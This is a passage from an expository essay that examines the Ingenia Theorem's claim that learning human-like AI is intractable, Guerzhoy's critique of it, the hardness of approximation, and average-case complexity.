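5. If its score is clearly better than chance, answer "Perfect". Otherwise answer "Chance".

The samples in the second step have to be fresh because a program could have memorised the training samples. If the true answer is "Perfect", a good program of the permitted length exists, so the learner must find a better-than-chance program with probability at least $\delta(n)$ on each run. If the true answer is "Chance", no program can do better than guessing, so the learner can't find one that does, whatever method it uses.

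Some numbers make this more concrete. Suppose each run of the learner has a 0.1 chance of success, and a successful run yields a program that is right 60 percent of the time. The probability that 44 runs all fail is

$$0.9^{44} \approx 0.0097$$

so 44 runs give us 99 percent confidence of at least one success.

We also need to recognise the success when we see it. A natural rule is to draw the line halfway, at 55 percent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that with $t$ test samples the measured accuracy is off by more than five percentage points with probability at most

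$$2e^{-2t(0.05)^2}$$

With 1,060 fresh samples, this comes to about 0.01, so they are enough to tell a program with 60 percent accuracy from one with 50 percent.

Keeping the best of 44 programs requires more test samples, because each additional program is another chance for one to pass by luck. With about 1,680 test samples per program, the chance that any of them passes the 55 percent mark by luck falls below one percent. The whole procedure then uses about 74,000 test samples and gives the wrong answer less than one percent of the time in either case, which is well within what BPP allows.

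If the learner is held to a lower standard, this takes more computation but remains tractable. If both the chance of success and the margin are $1/n^2$ and $n$ is 100, we need about 46,000 runs and about three billion test samples for each run. These numbers are large, but they grow only as a fixed power of $n$, which is all the proof requires. If the margin could shrink exponentially, the number of test samples would grow exponentially and the argument would fail, so the definition of AI-by-Learning excludes that case.

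A fast learner would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. By Hirahara's theorem, a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly. So if NP ⊄ BPP, no fast learner exists, which is the Ingenia Theorem.

The learner in this argument has to do well on the bank's locked pieces, which clearly don't resemble human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, quotes the article's appendix as requiring the learner to work "regardless of the distribution". His main objection is that nobody has shown human behaviour to be one of the distributions that make learning hard.

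### From the theorem to AGI

Van Rooij and colleagues draw several conclusions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI with the domain-general abilities of a human. These conclusions all depend on the assumption that human behaviour is among the hard cases. Even if that assumption is true, some of the conclusions go well beyond what the theorem proves.

The most modest conclusion drawn from the theorem is that AGI is not inevitable. The argument is that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice must have a fast procedure that is guaranteed to find the thing if it exists. The theorem rules out such a procedure, so it contradicts the claim of inevitability. This seems right if we take "inevitable" literally. But an optimist concedes little by accepting it, because many things happen that nobody could have guaranteed, and AGI could still be very likely.

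"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" also draws a much stronger conclusion, that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind", or like any coherent part of one. The mathematics gives this some support. The definition of AI-by-Learning asks only for a success probability of $1/n^d$, so every fast learner must have a lower chance of success than that on some instances. But a probability lower than $1/n^d$ need not be astronomically low for an $n$ that matters in practice. The theorem gives no probability for any particular project.

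They also write that scaling up to situations of human complexity will "necessarily" consume an "astronomical" amount of time and data. NP-hardness doesn't quite imply this. If NP ⊄ BPP, the time required grows faster than every polynomial, but it could still grow as slowly as $n^{\log_2 n}$. At $n = 100$ that is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ steps, which an exascale supercomputer would finish in 20 microseconds. At $n = 1{,}000$ the same machine would need about 25,000 years. Whether the amount is astronomical therefore depends on the true growth rate and on how many bits it takes to describe a human situation, and the theorem doesn't establish either.

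Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers could not avoid the problem by building vision, language and planning separately and then joining them. If both the building and the joining were tractable, building the whole mind would be too, which contradicts the theorem. The inference is valid, but it doesn't show which step would fail. The parts could all be easy to build and only the joining intractable, in which case engineers could produce many useful systems without ever producing a mind. To rule this out, van Rooij and colleagues add that capacities such as language and reasoning are already domain-general, unlike chess with its fixed board and rules, and that the theorem therefore applies to each of them directly.

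They also apply the theorem to existing systems. A company has limited time to train its AI, so it either uses a fast procedure or stops a slow one early. They conclude that either way the product will fail to meet even the theorem's low standard and will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", however impressive it looks, so they call such systems "decoys". Unlike the claims about future decades, this one can be tested now. If it is right, a system trained on human behaviour will do no better than chance, or only negligibly better, at matching what people do across the full range of situations.

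In 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the result for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They warn against using AI systems to replace human participants in experiments, and say that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. To calculate that, they would need a definite growth rate and size for human situations. They are more careful in a footnote to their preprint, where they restrict the theorem to performance that is human-level "in a domain-general sense" and accept that AI systems may predict or mimic what people do on well-circumscribed tasks.

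The press release for that article, Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, has the strongest wording. In it, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition" and will not even get close, whatever resources companies spend on them. The 2024 article makes the weaker claim that the task is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. For any fixed $n$ and $K$ there are only finitely many programs to try, and under the theorem's assumptions at least one of them works. An engineer with unlimited time could test them all, so the theorem can show at most that the search takes too long.

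## Does the proof apply to human behaviour?

If NP ⊄ BPP, the Ingenia Theorem is correct as a statement about learning in general. Whether it is also true of human behaviour depends on what $\mathcal{D}$ stands for. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol for two different things, and that their conclusion about AI depends on conflating them. He first posted the objection in 2024 and published it in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal where the theorem had appeared.

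### The two meanings of D

When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour, which they assume comes from computations in the mind of one person or the minds of a finite group. Their formal definition of AI-by-Learning requires only "a way of sampling from a distribution" and does not mention people. In the proof, they take an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give the learner its distribution, which they also call $\mathcal{D}$. This $\mathcal{D}$ can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, including the bank's locked pieces.

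The reduction needs this second meaning. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learner that works only on human behaviour. We give it samples from a bank where three employees can open the vault. The correct answer is "Perfect", but the learner may not find the short program with their three keys. If its best program is right only half the time, the procedure wrongly answers "Chance". So Dr. Ingenia's learner does not give us a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and its existence would not contradict Hirahara's theorem.

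Guerzhoy concludes that the argument fails on either meaning of $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ can be any distribution, the proof works, but AI-by-Learning is "misnamed", because it is the general problem of learning a tractable function from examples. Theorists have accepted since the 1980s that some tractable functions are infeasible to learn. If $\mathcal{D}$ is human behaviour, the name fits, but nobody has reduced Perfect-vs-Chance to that version of the problem.

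He compares the mistake to calling one particular formula intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete. The formula might, for example, have at most two variables in each clause, and a computer can solve any such formula quickly. If one variable's value doesn't satisfy a clause, the other's must, so the computer only has to follow chains of forced values.

Van Rooij has suggested on social media that it matters that the proof allows only distributions that a fast program can sample from. Human behaviour probably belongs to this class, if brains compute only tractable functions. But some distributions in the class can be hard without human behaviour being one of them. As Guerzhoy points out, the class also includes distributions that plainly have nothing to do with people, such as ones that produce gibberish nobody would write.

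The objection also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions give a "reliable lower-bound" on the difficulty of building human-like AI. Perfect data make her task easier, but requiring her method to succeed on every distribution in the class makes it harder, since a real engineer's method has to succeed on only one. Nobody has shown that her task is easier overall, as a lower bound requires.

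### Replacing AGI with ImageNet

Guerzhoy tests the argument by applying it to something computers already do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to classify them. In this version of the argument, a situation is a photograph and the right behaviour is its label. With the 1,000 labels of the standard benchmark, the chance level is 0.1 percent, and a learner has to do only slightly better. The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance works as before, because the proof uses no fact about $\mathcal{D}$ that distinguishes people from photographs. The same reasoning therefore implies that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable.

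The argument implies that classifying ImageNet is intractable, yet engineers have done it. Guerzhoy lists three possible explanations: the formal definition does not capture what it means for a task to be intractable, the proof has a flaw, or the task is intractable and engineers did it anyway. To address the third, he offers the simpler task of deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program only has to add up the pixel values and divide by the number of pixels, but the same argument would make learning this task intractable too.

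The proof would need a premise about people to apply to them but not to photographs. Van Rooij and Guest could reply that these tasks are the narrow kind they exempt in the footnote to their preprint, and that human thinking is domain-general. That difference may well affect how hard learning is, but no step of the proof depends on how many domains the situations cover. The fixed size of ImageNet's photographs is not a reason to exempt them either, since the brightness task stays easy however large the images are.

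### Defining human behaviour

Such a premise is hard to supply. A reduction to real human behaviour would have to turn every instance of some hard problem into situations where people's responses reveal the answer. Proving that it worked would require a mathematical description of how people respond, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy allows that researchers could perhaps check the link by experiment instead. Without such a description, optimists can't prove that human behaviour is learnable either. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy says that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, this will probably happen before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

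What we know about people suggests that human behaviour is not so varied that $\mathcal{D}$ is "almost" arbitrary. When people play chess, for example, their moves follow the rules. One might still try to avoid the definition by arguing that $\mathcal{D}$ is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy would find a proof of this highly interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues do not give one.

This kind of structure matters a lot because the theorem sets a low bar. Suppose a program names a chess move by its starting and target squares, which gives 4,096 combinations. In a typical position, about 35 of these are legal, and perhaps five are moves a person might play. A program that picks a combination at random will choose one of those five about 0.12 percent of the time. A program that uses only the rules of chess to pick a random legal move will do so about 14 percent of the time. Even if only one situation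 in a thousand were a chess position, and the program guessed at random everywhere else, it would beat chance by about 0.014 percentage points overall. This counts as success in AI-by-Learning, as long as chess positions do not become too rare as situations get longer.

So human behaviour is almost certainly not one of the distributions on which every fast method stays at chance. Imitating people well may still be intractable, but showing this would take a different theorem, one that defines success as more than beating chance.

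### Inductive bias

A learning method's inductive bias is its built-in preference for some patterns over others. The No Free Lunch theorems show that no method can learn without one. For example, there are eight possible three-bit inputs, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules that give each input a yes-or-no output. Once a learner has seen the outputs for six inputs, four rules still fit, one for each combination of outputs for the other two. If all 256 rules were equally likely to begin with, no learner could predict the unseen outputs better than a coin toss.

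Now suppose the learner assumes that the output either copies or reverses one of the three bits. Only six rules remain, and three well-chosen examples are enough to identify the right one. If the assumption is false, the learner may never find the right rule.

The Ingenia Theorem differs because it covers only distributions that some short program can predict. With unlimited time, a learner could learn any of these by preferring short programs. For example, suppose a program of at most 1,000 bits predicts a distribution perfectly. Fewer than $2^{1001}$ programs are that short. By a standard bound, about 7,000 samples are enough to be 99 percent sure that every such program that fits all the samples is at least 90 percent accurate. The difficulty is finding one that fits among so many candidates.

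The bottleneck is therefore time, not data. Guerzhoy reads van Rooij and colleagues' article as implicitly arguing that language models would need exponentially many examples, and the article does say that the number of samples would be astronomical. The theorem does not support this, because the number of samples needed to pick out a good program grows only in proportion to the program's length.

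To learn quickly, a learner has to search in a way that suits the patterns it is looking for. The convolutional network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on ImageNet applies the same small detectors all over an image, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Researchers believe that this built-in bias makes such networks particularly easy to train on photographs. Guerzhoy argues that a proof about human behaviour would probably have to deal with biases that suit human behaviour in the same way. He grants that engineers may never find the right bias for AGI, but nobody has proved that they can't. Following David Hume, he adds that whether induction works is a contingent fact about the universe, so an argument that it must fail in some case needs evidence about our universe.

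Children are some evidence that a suitable bias exists. They learn to behave as people do within a couple of decades, and if the tractable cognition thesis is right, their brains compute only tractable functions. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Noam Chomsky and colleagues contrasted ChatGPT with a child, who acquires a language quickly and from "minuscule data". Guerzhoy tentatively reads this as a claim that language models could not learn what the child learns. But if the child's brain is a kind of computer, then at least one computer learns human behaviour quickly. Its advantage may be structure that evolution built in. Engineers could find that structure very hard to discover, but this difficulty would not show that no good learning method exists.

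### People with pen and paper

The most promising repair starts from people's ability to follow instructions. When justifying another assumption, van Rooij and colleagues mention the standard view that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute any computable function. If so, human behaviour could include the outputs of any algorithm, and some of those outputs are hard to learn.

In the bank example, a clerk who knows the keys of three employees who can open the vault could receive the locked pieces, unlock them by hand and write down the secret. She would have at most 15 pieces to unlock, each by comparing two strings of 1,000 bits, which would take at most a little over four hours at one bit a second. Her answers are human behaviour, and anyone who sees only the locked pieces and her answers faces the kind of problem that Hirahara proved hard. So human behaviour can include functions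 that are hard to learn from inputs and outputs alone.

Guerzhoy replies that such cases may be hard only because the data lack necessary information. His example is the one-time pad, a method of encryption in which the sender has a secret string of random bits as long as the message. Wherever the pad has a 1, the sender flips that bit of the message, so the message 1011 and the pad 0110 give 1101. Each of the 16 possible pads turns 1011 into a different string, so all 16 outputs are equally likely to anyone without the pad. No learner, however long it ran, could predict what the sender will write, and neither could another person. This failure to learn human behaviour therefore shows nothing about AI. Guerzhoy accepts that other cases may be less artificial, but says that someone has to make the argument for them.

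The clerk is a less artificial case, since a learner with unlimited time could work out how to predict her answers, but it has much the same weakness. If the keys are on a sheet in front of her, they are part of the situation, and a program can read them and follow the same instructions. If they are secret, a program can be human-like without them, because AI-by-Learning requires only something that people might do in that situation, and people with different keys would write down different answers. A program would have to recover her keys only to imitate this particular clerk, and failing to do so would affect only its imitation of her work at the bank.

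The repair would be more serious if every human brain contained something like a key, an inherited structure that shapes behaviour in a way no fast learner could work out from the outside. Guerzhoy mentions cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way that nobody knows how to reverse efficiently, as an example of a mechanism that would make behaviour unlearnable. Children would be born with the key, so their success in learning to behave like other humans would not show that a machine could learn to do so. Nobody has shown that human brains contain such a structure, or ruled it out.

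Using pen and paper also leaves a record of intermediate results, which people write down because they can't hold long calculations in their heads. This writing is behaviour, so Dr. Ingenia can sample it. Guerzhoy suggests that including these steps in the data may make learning easier. Suppose a calculation on 100 bits takes 50 steps, each of which combines two bits already on the page using one of the 16 possible rules for two inputs. A learner that sees only the final answer has more than $10^{244}$ sequences of steps to choose from. If it sees every step, it can work on one at a time, with about 6.2 million candidates in total for all 50 steps.

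Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that even a very simple model, which predicts each symbol from a weighted sum of the earlier ones, can approximate any efficiently computable function if its training examples include suitable intermediate steps. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi and colleagues (2025) found that when a procedure applies one fixed rule repeatedly, the number of examples needed to learn it does not have to grow with the number of steps. They also described a simple family of rules that can express any computation and that a computer can learn efficiently from worked examples.

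Neither result covers thoughts that people never write down, and real training data omit much of the working that people do on scrap paper. But the repair counts arbitrary algorithms as human behaviour because people can carry them out with pen and paper, and people tend to write down their steps when they do this.

Guerzhoy also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may use only known algorithms or close variants of them. If the training data include code for all of these, a learner could probably pick them up from it. He concedes that nobody has written code that behaves like a person in general, or shown that it is possible.

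### The theorem's authors in 2026

Van Rooij and Guest did not address Guerzhoy's objection in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, but they did soften some of their wording. They had written in the preprint that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way, and they changed this in the journal version to say that the systems cannot "realistically" do so in a reliable, domain-general way.

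The theorem does refute one tempting argument for AGI: given enough data, machine learning can learn any pattern that a fast program could produce; human behaviour is such a pattern; so machine learning will learn it. The first premise is false under standard assumptions. Optimists therefore need some reason to think that human behaviour is one of the learnable patterns. Guerzhoy says explicitly that he has not shown that it is, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

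### Every distribution, or this one

Van Rooij and colleagues prove the first of these statements, and their conclusion about AI needs something like the second:

- For every fast learning method, there is some distribution on which it fails.
- Every fast learning method fails on human behaviour.

Different methods can fail on different distributions, and none of those has to be human behaviour. On van Rooij and colleagues' assumptions, the second statement is false. They grant that some program behaves as people do. A method that ignores its samples and prints that program would be fast and would succeed on human behaviour, though it would fail on almost every other distribution. This method is useless to engineers, who don't know which program to print. But it shows that what matters is how hard it would be for people to find a method that works, which depends on what they already know.

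Even a valid proof about human behaviour would cover only methods that learn about people from samples of what they do. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Dr. Ingenia can use "any means or methods", but the formal problem gives her only a size limit and a way of sampling. In the bank example, an engineer who found the right three keys in a drawer could write the program at once, without solving any hard problem. Detailed brain scans might provide a similar shortcut for the human mind. Van Rooij and Guest also cite a 2021 paper by Rich and colleagues, *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?*, as proof that generating theories of the mind is intractable. But that paper is about inferring mental processes from observed behaviour, so it doesn't rule out using brain scans either.

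Other methods do not train a system to imitate people. A chess program can learn from the results of games against itself, and a program that writes mathematical proofs can learn from whether a proof checker accepts them. Such tasks may be hard for other reasons. But a system trained in this way could reach human-level ability without behaving like a human, and AI-by-Learning does not model how anyone would build it.

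## Does settling for approximate answers remove the difficulty?

Settling for approximate answers does not always remove the difficulty, because some problems stay NP-hard even then. A common reply to the impossibility arguments is that minds only approximate, so machines would only have to approximate too. Some psychologists who model people as Bayesian reasoners, such as Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alan Yuille, have suggested that the mind gets by with heuristics, random samples or answers that are good enough. The reply sounds plausible because rough arithmetic is much easier than exact arithmetic, but not every problem is like arithmetic, and "approximate" can mean several different things.

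### Three kinds of approximation

Kwisthout and van Rooij (2013), in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, distinguish three kinds:

- A **value-approximation** is a solution that is nearly as good as the best one.
- A **structure-approximation** is a solution that looks like the best one.
- An **expectation-approximation** is an answer that is very likely to be the best one, with a small chance of error.

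Suppose a detective has three yes-or-no questions about a murder: whether the butler did it, whether the killer used poison, and whether the motive was money. Given the evidence, the most probable explanation is "yes, yes, yes", with a probability of 0.31. "No, no, no" has a probability of 0.30, and "yes, yes, no" has 0.02.

The explanation "no, no, no" is 97 percent as probable as the best one but disagrees with it on every question. "Yes, yes, no" agrees with the best explanation on two questions out of three but is only about a fifteenth as probable. A detective who finds the best explanation in 99 cases out of 100 and guesses in the other gives an expectation-approximation, though that guess may be far less probable than the best explanation and disagree with it on most questions.

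A proof that one kind of approximation is easy therefore doesn't show whether the others are. Van Rooij and Todd Wareham argued in 2012 that this matters for any theory on which people optimise something. Kwisthout and van Rooij ask anyone who says that approximation makes a theory tractable to define the kind of approximation they mean. If that kind is still NP-hard in general, they also ask for the features of the input that stay small, a proof that the task is tractable when those features are small, and evidence that they stay small in everyday life.

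### Approximate Bayesian inference

*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) collects the known results on finding the most probable explanation of some observations in a Bayesian network. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation that is nearly as probable. Even finding one whose probability is at least $q$ is NP-hard for any fixed $q$ between 0 and 1, so lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.01 does not remove the difficulty.

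Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a single probability is also hard. To see why, consider the network built from a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables, where each variable is a fair coin toss, and add an alarm. The alarm always rings if the coins satisfy the formula, and otherwise it rings by accident with probability $2^{-110}$. Suppose the alarm has rung. How likely is it that the coins satisfy the formula?

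If the formula has no solution, the answer is 0. If it has at least one, the coins hit on a solution with probability at least $2^{-100}$, which is 1,024 times the chance of an accident. The answer is then at least

$$\frac{2^{-100}}{2^{-100} + 2^{-110}} = \frac{1024}{1025} \approx 0.999$$

We could therefore use even a method that only gets within 0.4 of the right probability to determine whether the formula has a solution. To estimate the probability by sampling, we would toss the coins many times and keep only the runs in which the alarm rings. This fails because the first such run takes about $2^{100}$ attempts if the formula has a single solution.

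Psychologists who write sampling programs often find that the programs are fast and accurate, but Kwisthout and colleagues explain that they work well only on some of the inputs that the theory covers. If the network has a low treewidth, for example, even finding the most probable explanation exactly is tractable, so the tractability comes from restricting the input rather than from approximating. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) object to appeals to heuristics on similar grounds, and propose revising the theory itself so that the function it attributes to people is tractable.

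In other cases both are necessary. Kwisthout and van Rooij give the example of finding the explanation that is most probable in the largest number of possible worlds. Suppose a doctor does not know 100 yes-or-no facts about a patient's background. Each combination of these facts is a possible world, and she wants the diagnosis that is most probable in the largest number of the $2^{100}$ worlds. She can pick a few worlds at random, find the most probable diagnosis in each, and take a majority vote instead of checking them all.

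If 80 percent of the worlds favour the same diagnosis, 13 samples are enough for the vote to be right more than 99 percent of the time. If two diagnoses are split 50.1 to 49.9, she needs about 1.35 million samples for the same accuracy. If one diagnosis leads by a single world, the number of samples she needs grows exponentially with the number of unknown facts. The method is therefore tractable only if the unknown facts rarely change the diagnosis. The network must also have low treewidth and few possible values for each variable. Kwisthout and van Rooij think human beliefs may meet these conditions, but they know of no study that directly confirms the condition about unknown facts.

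### How close can a fast method get?

NP-hard problems differ enormously in how well fast methods can approximate them. The knapsack problem, for example, is to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a given target. A polynomial-time method can get as close as one likes to the best possible total, because rounding the numbers leaves far fewer totals to keep track of.

Other problems have a definite limit. In the problem called Max-Cut, a host wants to divide guests between two rooms so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are apart. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half the pairs on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method:

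1. Give each guest an arrow in a space with many dimensions, all starting from the same point.
2. Turn the arrows so that rivals point as far apart as possible. A pair at an angle $\theta$ scores $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, which is 1 if they point in opposite directions. Computers can find the arrangement with the highest total score quickly, to any desired precision.
3. Cut the space in half at random through the starting point, and send the guests on each side to a different room.

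The total score is at least the number of pairs that the best division separates, since any division corresponds to an arrangement with arrows in just two opposite directions. The random cut separates a pair with probability $\theta/\pi$. The method therefore separates, on average, at least this share of the best possible number:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2} \approx 0.878$$

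The worst case is an angle of about 134 degrees, where a pair scores 0.845 but ends up apart only 74.2 percent of the time.

For decades nobody knew whether a cleverer method could do better. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) reports that the best NP-hardness result ruled out only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941. Subhash Khot's unique games conjecture of 2002 offered a way to close the gap. It concerns networks in which each point gets one of a fixed number of colours, and each link has a rule matching every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the colours are easy to find by trying each colour for one point and letting the rules determine the rest. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard if a few rules have to fail. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard even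 to tell networks where 99 percent of the rules can hold from networks where at most 1 percent can, and the same would be true for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

OpenAI published its models' proof of the conjecture in October 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the mathematics that the company released, describes the proof as a reduction from 3-SAT, with the full statement checked in the proof-checking language Lean. Khot and three colleagues had already shown that if the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better ratio for Max-Cut than Goemans and Williamson's. So if P ≠ NP, a polynomial-time method can guarantee a host 0.878 but not 0.879. Prasad Raghavendra had extended this result to every constraint satisfaction problem, a large family that includes 3-SAT, by showing that a similar method gives the best possible guarantee for each.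 In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports, citing the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, that OpenAI's release also contains proofs of these limits that do not rely on the conjecture.

The limit depends on which inputs the method has to handle. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) studies parties where nobody has more than $d$ rivals. It gives a method that improves on 0.878 by roughly $1/d$, and shows that no fast method can improve on 0.878 by much more than that.

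For some problems, no fixed level of approximation is tractable. Suppose three time slots are enough to schedule all of a university's exams without a clash for any student. Fei and colleagues proved that finding a clash-free timetable is still NP-hard if a thousand slots are allowed, or any larger fixed number. However, the best known polynomial-time method needs slightly fewer than $n^{0.2}$ slots for $n$ exams. Ignoring constant factors, it would not need a thousand slots until there were $10^{15}$ exams. Hardness of approximation, like NP-hardness in general, concerns how difficulty grows with input size on the worst inputs.

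### The standard in the Ingenia Theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues anticipated the reply that approximation is enough, so they require their learner only to beat chance by a small margin. They call this "an extremely low bar", and when the task is conversation, even a useless program can clear it.

The proof allows only two possible replies, so chance is one half and beating it is a meaningful test. In conversation, a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{80}$ possible strings of 20 words. Even if $10^{20}$ of them were things a person might say in answer to a given prompt, a random string would be human-like with probability $10^{-60}$. A model that gives a human-like reply to 1 percent of prompts therefore beats chance by almost exactly 1 percentage point. If prompts have 10,000 bits and the required margin is $1/n$, or 0.01 percentage points, the model's margin is about 100 times what is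 required.

A program that ignores the prompt and always answers "Sorry, could you explain that?" would probably do at least as well, since people might say this in answer to a great many prompts.

Beating chance is a demanding standard only if the learner has to do it on every distribution. Suppose three programs each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them is right 64.8 percent of the time. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that one can turn a slight advantage into high accuracy in a similar way, by training later programs on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, provided the learner also beats chance on those harder mixtures of cases. If a learner beats chance only on a single distribution, such as human conversation, there may be no way to turn its slight advantage into high accuracy.

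The theorem could still limit how well performance holds up as situations get longer. The margin has to stay above $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$ as the length $n$ grows, so a good score at one length does not show that a system meets this condition. For example, two programs might both give human-like replies to 1 percent of 1,000-bit prompts. The first program's share falls in inverse proportion to length, so it still succeeds on 0.1 percent of 10,000-bit prompts. The second program's share falls to a hundredth of its previous value with every additional 1,000 bits, so at 10,000 bits it is down to $10^{-20}$. On the distributions that make learning hard, no fast learner can reliably find programs like the first one. Van Rooij and colleagues have this in mind when they say that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up". Testing this would require measuring how human-like a system is at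 many different lengths.

For human conversation, however, the program that always asks for an explanation shows that the share of human-like replies need not collapse. People are, if anything, more likely to ask for an explanation when a prompt is long and confusing. Van Rooij and colleagues could demand human-like replies to 99 percent of prompts. They would then need a result more like the one for Max-Cut, but nobody has found a level of accuracy above which imitating people becomes NP-hard.

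### Does general intelligence need exact answers?

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that approximation is the wrong goal for general intelligence, because a generally intelligent system must be able to reason deductively and one wrong step makes a deduction worthless. The usual approach to machine learning, which they call statistical learning, aims for a low average error on inputs like those in the training data. They want developers to aim instead for exact learning, which means being right on every well-formed input.

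They reason that the developer of a general-purpose system does not know what people will use it for, so the system has to do well on every possible distribution of inputs $\rho$. But one possible distribution consists of nothing but the input on which the system does worst. Doing well on every distribution is therefore the same as doing well on every input:

$$\sup_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\text{error}(x)\big] \;=\; \sup_{x}\; \text{error}(x)$$

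A program can be nearly perfect on average and still fail this test. For example, a program might add ten-digit numbers correctly except that it drops a carried 1 after passing it through five columns in a row. On random numbers this happens about once in 44,000 sums. But the program always gets 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong, and a user who mostly asked about sums like that would find it useless. György and colleagues prove that even for some very simple rules, ordinary learners will pick up such a shortcut unless someone tailors the learner and the training data to the task or supplies an enormous number of examples. Their result covers transformers, the neural networks behind language models, when developers train them in the usual way.

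This is an argument about how to train AI, not an impossibility argument, since György and colleagues think exact learning is achievable. Exact learning also seems too strong a requirement for human-level AI. People who add ten-digit numbers by hand make far more than one mistake in 44,000 sums, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. György and colleagues accept that a system may not strictly need to handle every new situation in practice. Many of their examples of failure are now old, such as GPT-4 solving 0.6 percent of a set of travel-planning problems. They acknowledge that reported failures are often fixed in newer models, but doubt that the fixes address the underlying problem.

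An unreliable system can also produce exact results if something else checks its work. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the mathematical problems it received. But when the AI writes a proof in Lean, the checker rejects any proof with a gap, so failed attempts waste computing time but do not lead to false theorems. The proof of the unique games conjecture passed this check. Problems in NP suit this approach because, by definition, a computer can check their solutions quickly. Many of the tasks that György and colleagues have in mind, such as navigating tax law in ordinary language, have no such checker, so a rare error can go unnoticed.

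Human-level AI needs only a value-approximation, because a plan that works as well as a person's counts even if no person would have thought of it. Human-like AI needs something closer to a structure-approximation, which may be harder or easier to find. Accepting the right kind of approximation can make a task tractable, as it does for the knapsack problem. But for some problems, such as Bayesian inference, even a rough answer is NP-hard to find, so a fast method can succeed only if its inputs are easier than the worst cases.

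## Are the hard cases the ones that occur?

Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables, yet there are formulas with a few hundred variables that no existing program can solve. How hard such a problem is in practice depends on where its inputs come from, and the same is true of imitating people. Average-case complexity is the branch of complexity theory that studies this dependence.

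### Attaching a distribution to a problem

Leonid Levin laid the foundations of average-case complexity theory in 1986, according to Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity*. He paired each problem with a probability distribution over its inputs, so the same problem can be hard under one distribution and easy under another.

"Easy on average" is surprisingly hard to define. Suppose a program takes $n$ steps on almost every $n$-bit input but $2^n$ steps on one input in $2^n$. Its average running time is about $n + 1$. If a second program then takes the square of the first program's time on each input, the single bad input pushes the combined average above $2^n$. Under a definition based on average running time, the first program is therefore fast and the combination slow, although everywhere else in the theory, squaring a fast program's running time leaves it fast.

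Levin's definition avoids this by limiting how many inputs a method can be slow on. In the restatement in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995), the method must, for any share $\delta$, return "don't know" on at most a share $\delta$ of the inputs and the right answer on the rest. Its running time must be polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\delta$. Under this definition, finding a slow input by random sampling takes roughly as long as the method needs to solve that input.

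The Ingenia Theorem involves random samples, but it is still a worst-case result. An average-case version would have to specify which distributions are typical and show that learning fails on those.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo describes five worlds we might be living in, given what theorists can prove. He illustrates them with Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem Gauss cannot solve. Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards.

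- **Algorithmica:** P = NP, or something close to it. Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse can check.
- **Heuristica:** Problems in NP are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Hard problems exist, but Grouse needs about as long to find one as Gauss needs to solve it.
- **Pessiland:** Typical problems can be hard, but there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Grouse can defeat Gauss but cannot produce the answer either.
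- **Minicrypt:** One-way functions exist, so Grouse can start from an answer and work forwards to a hard problem. Strangers still cannot agree on a secret over an open line.
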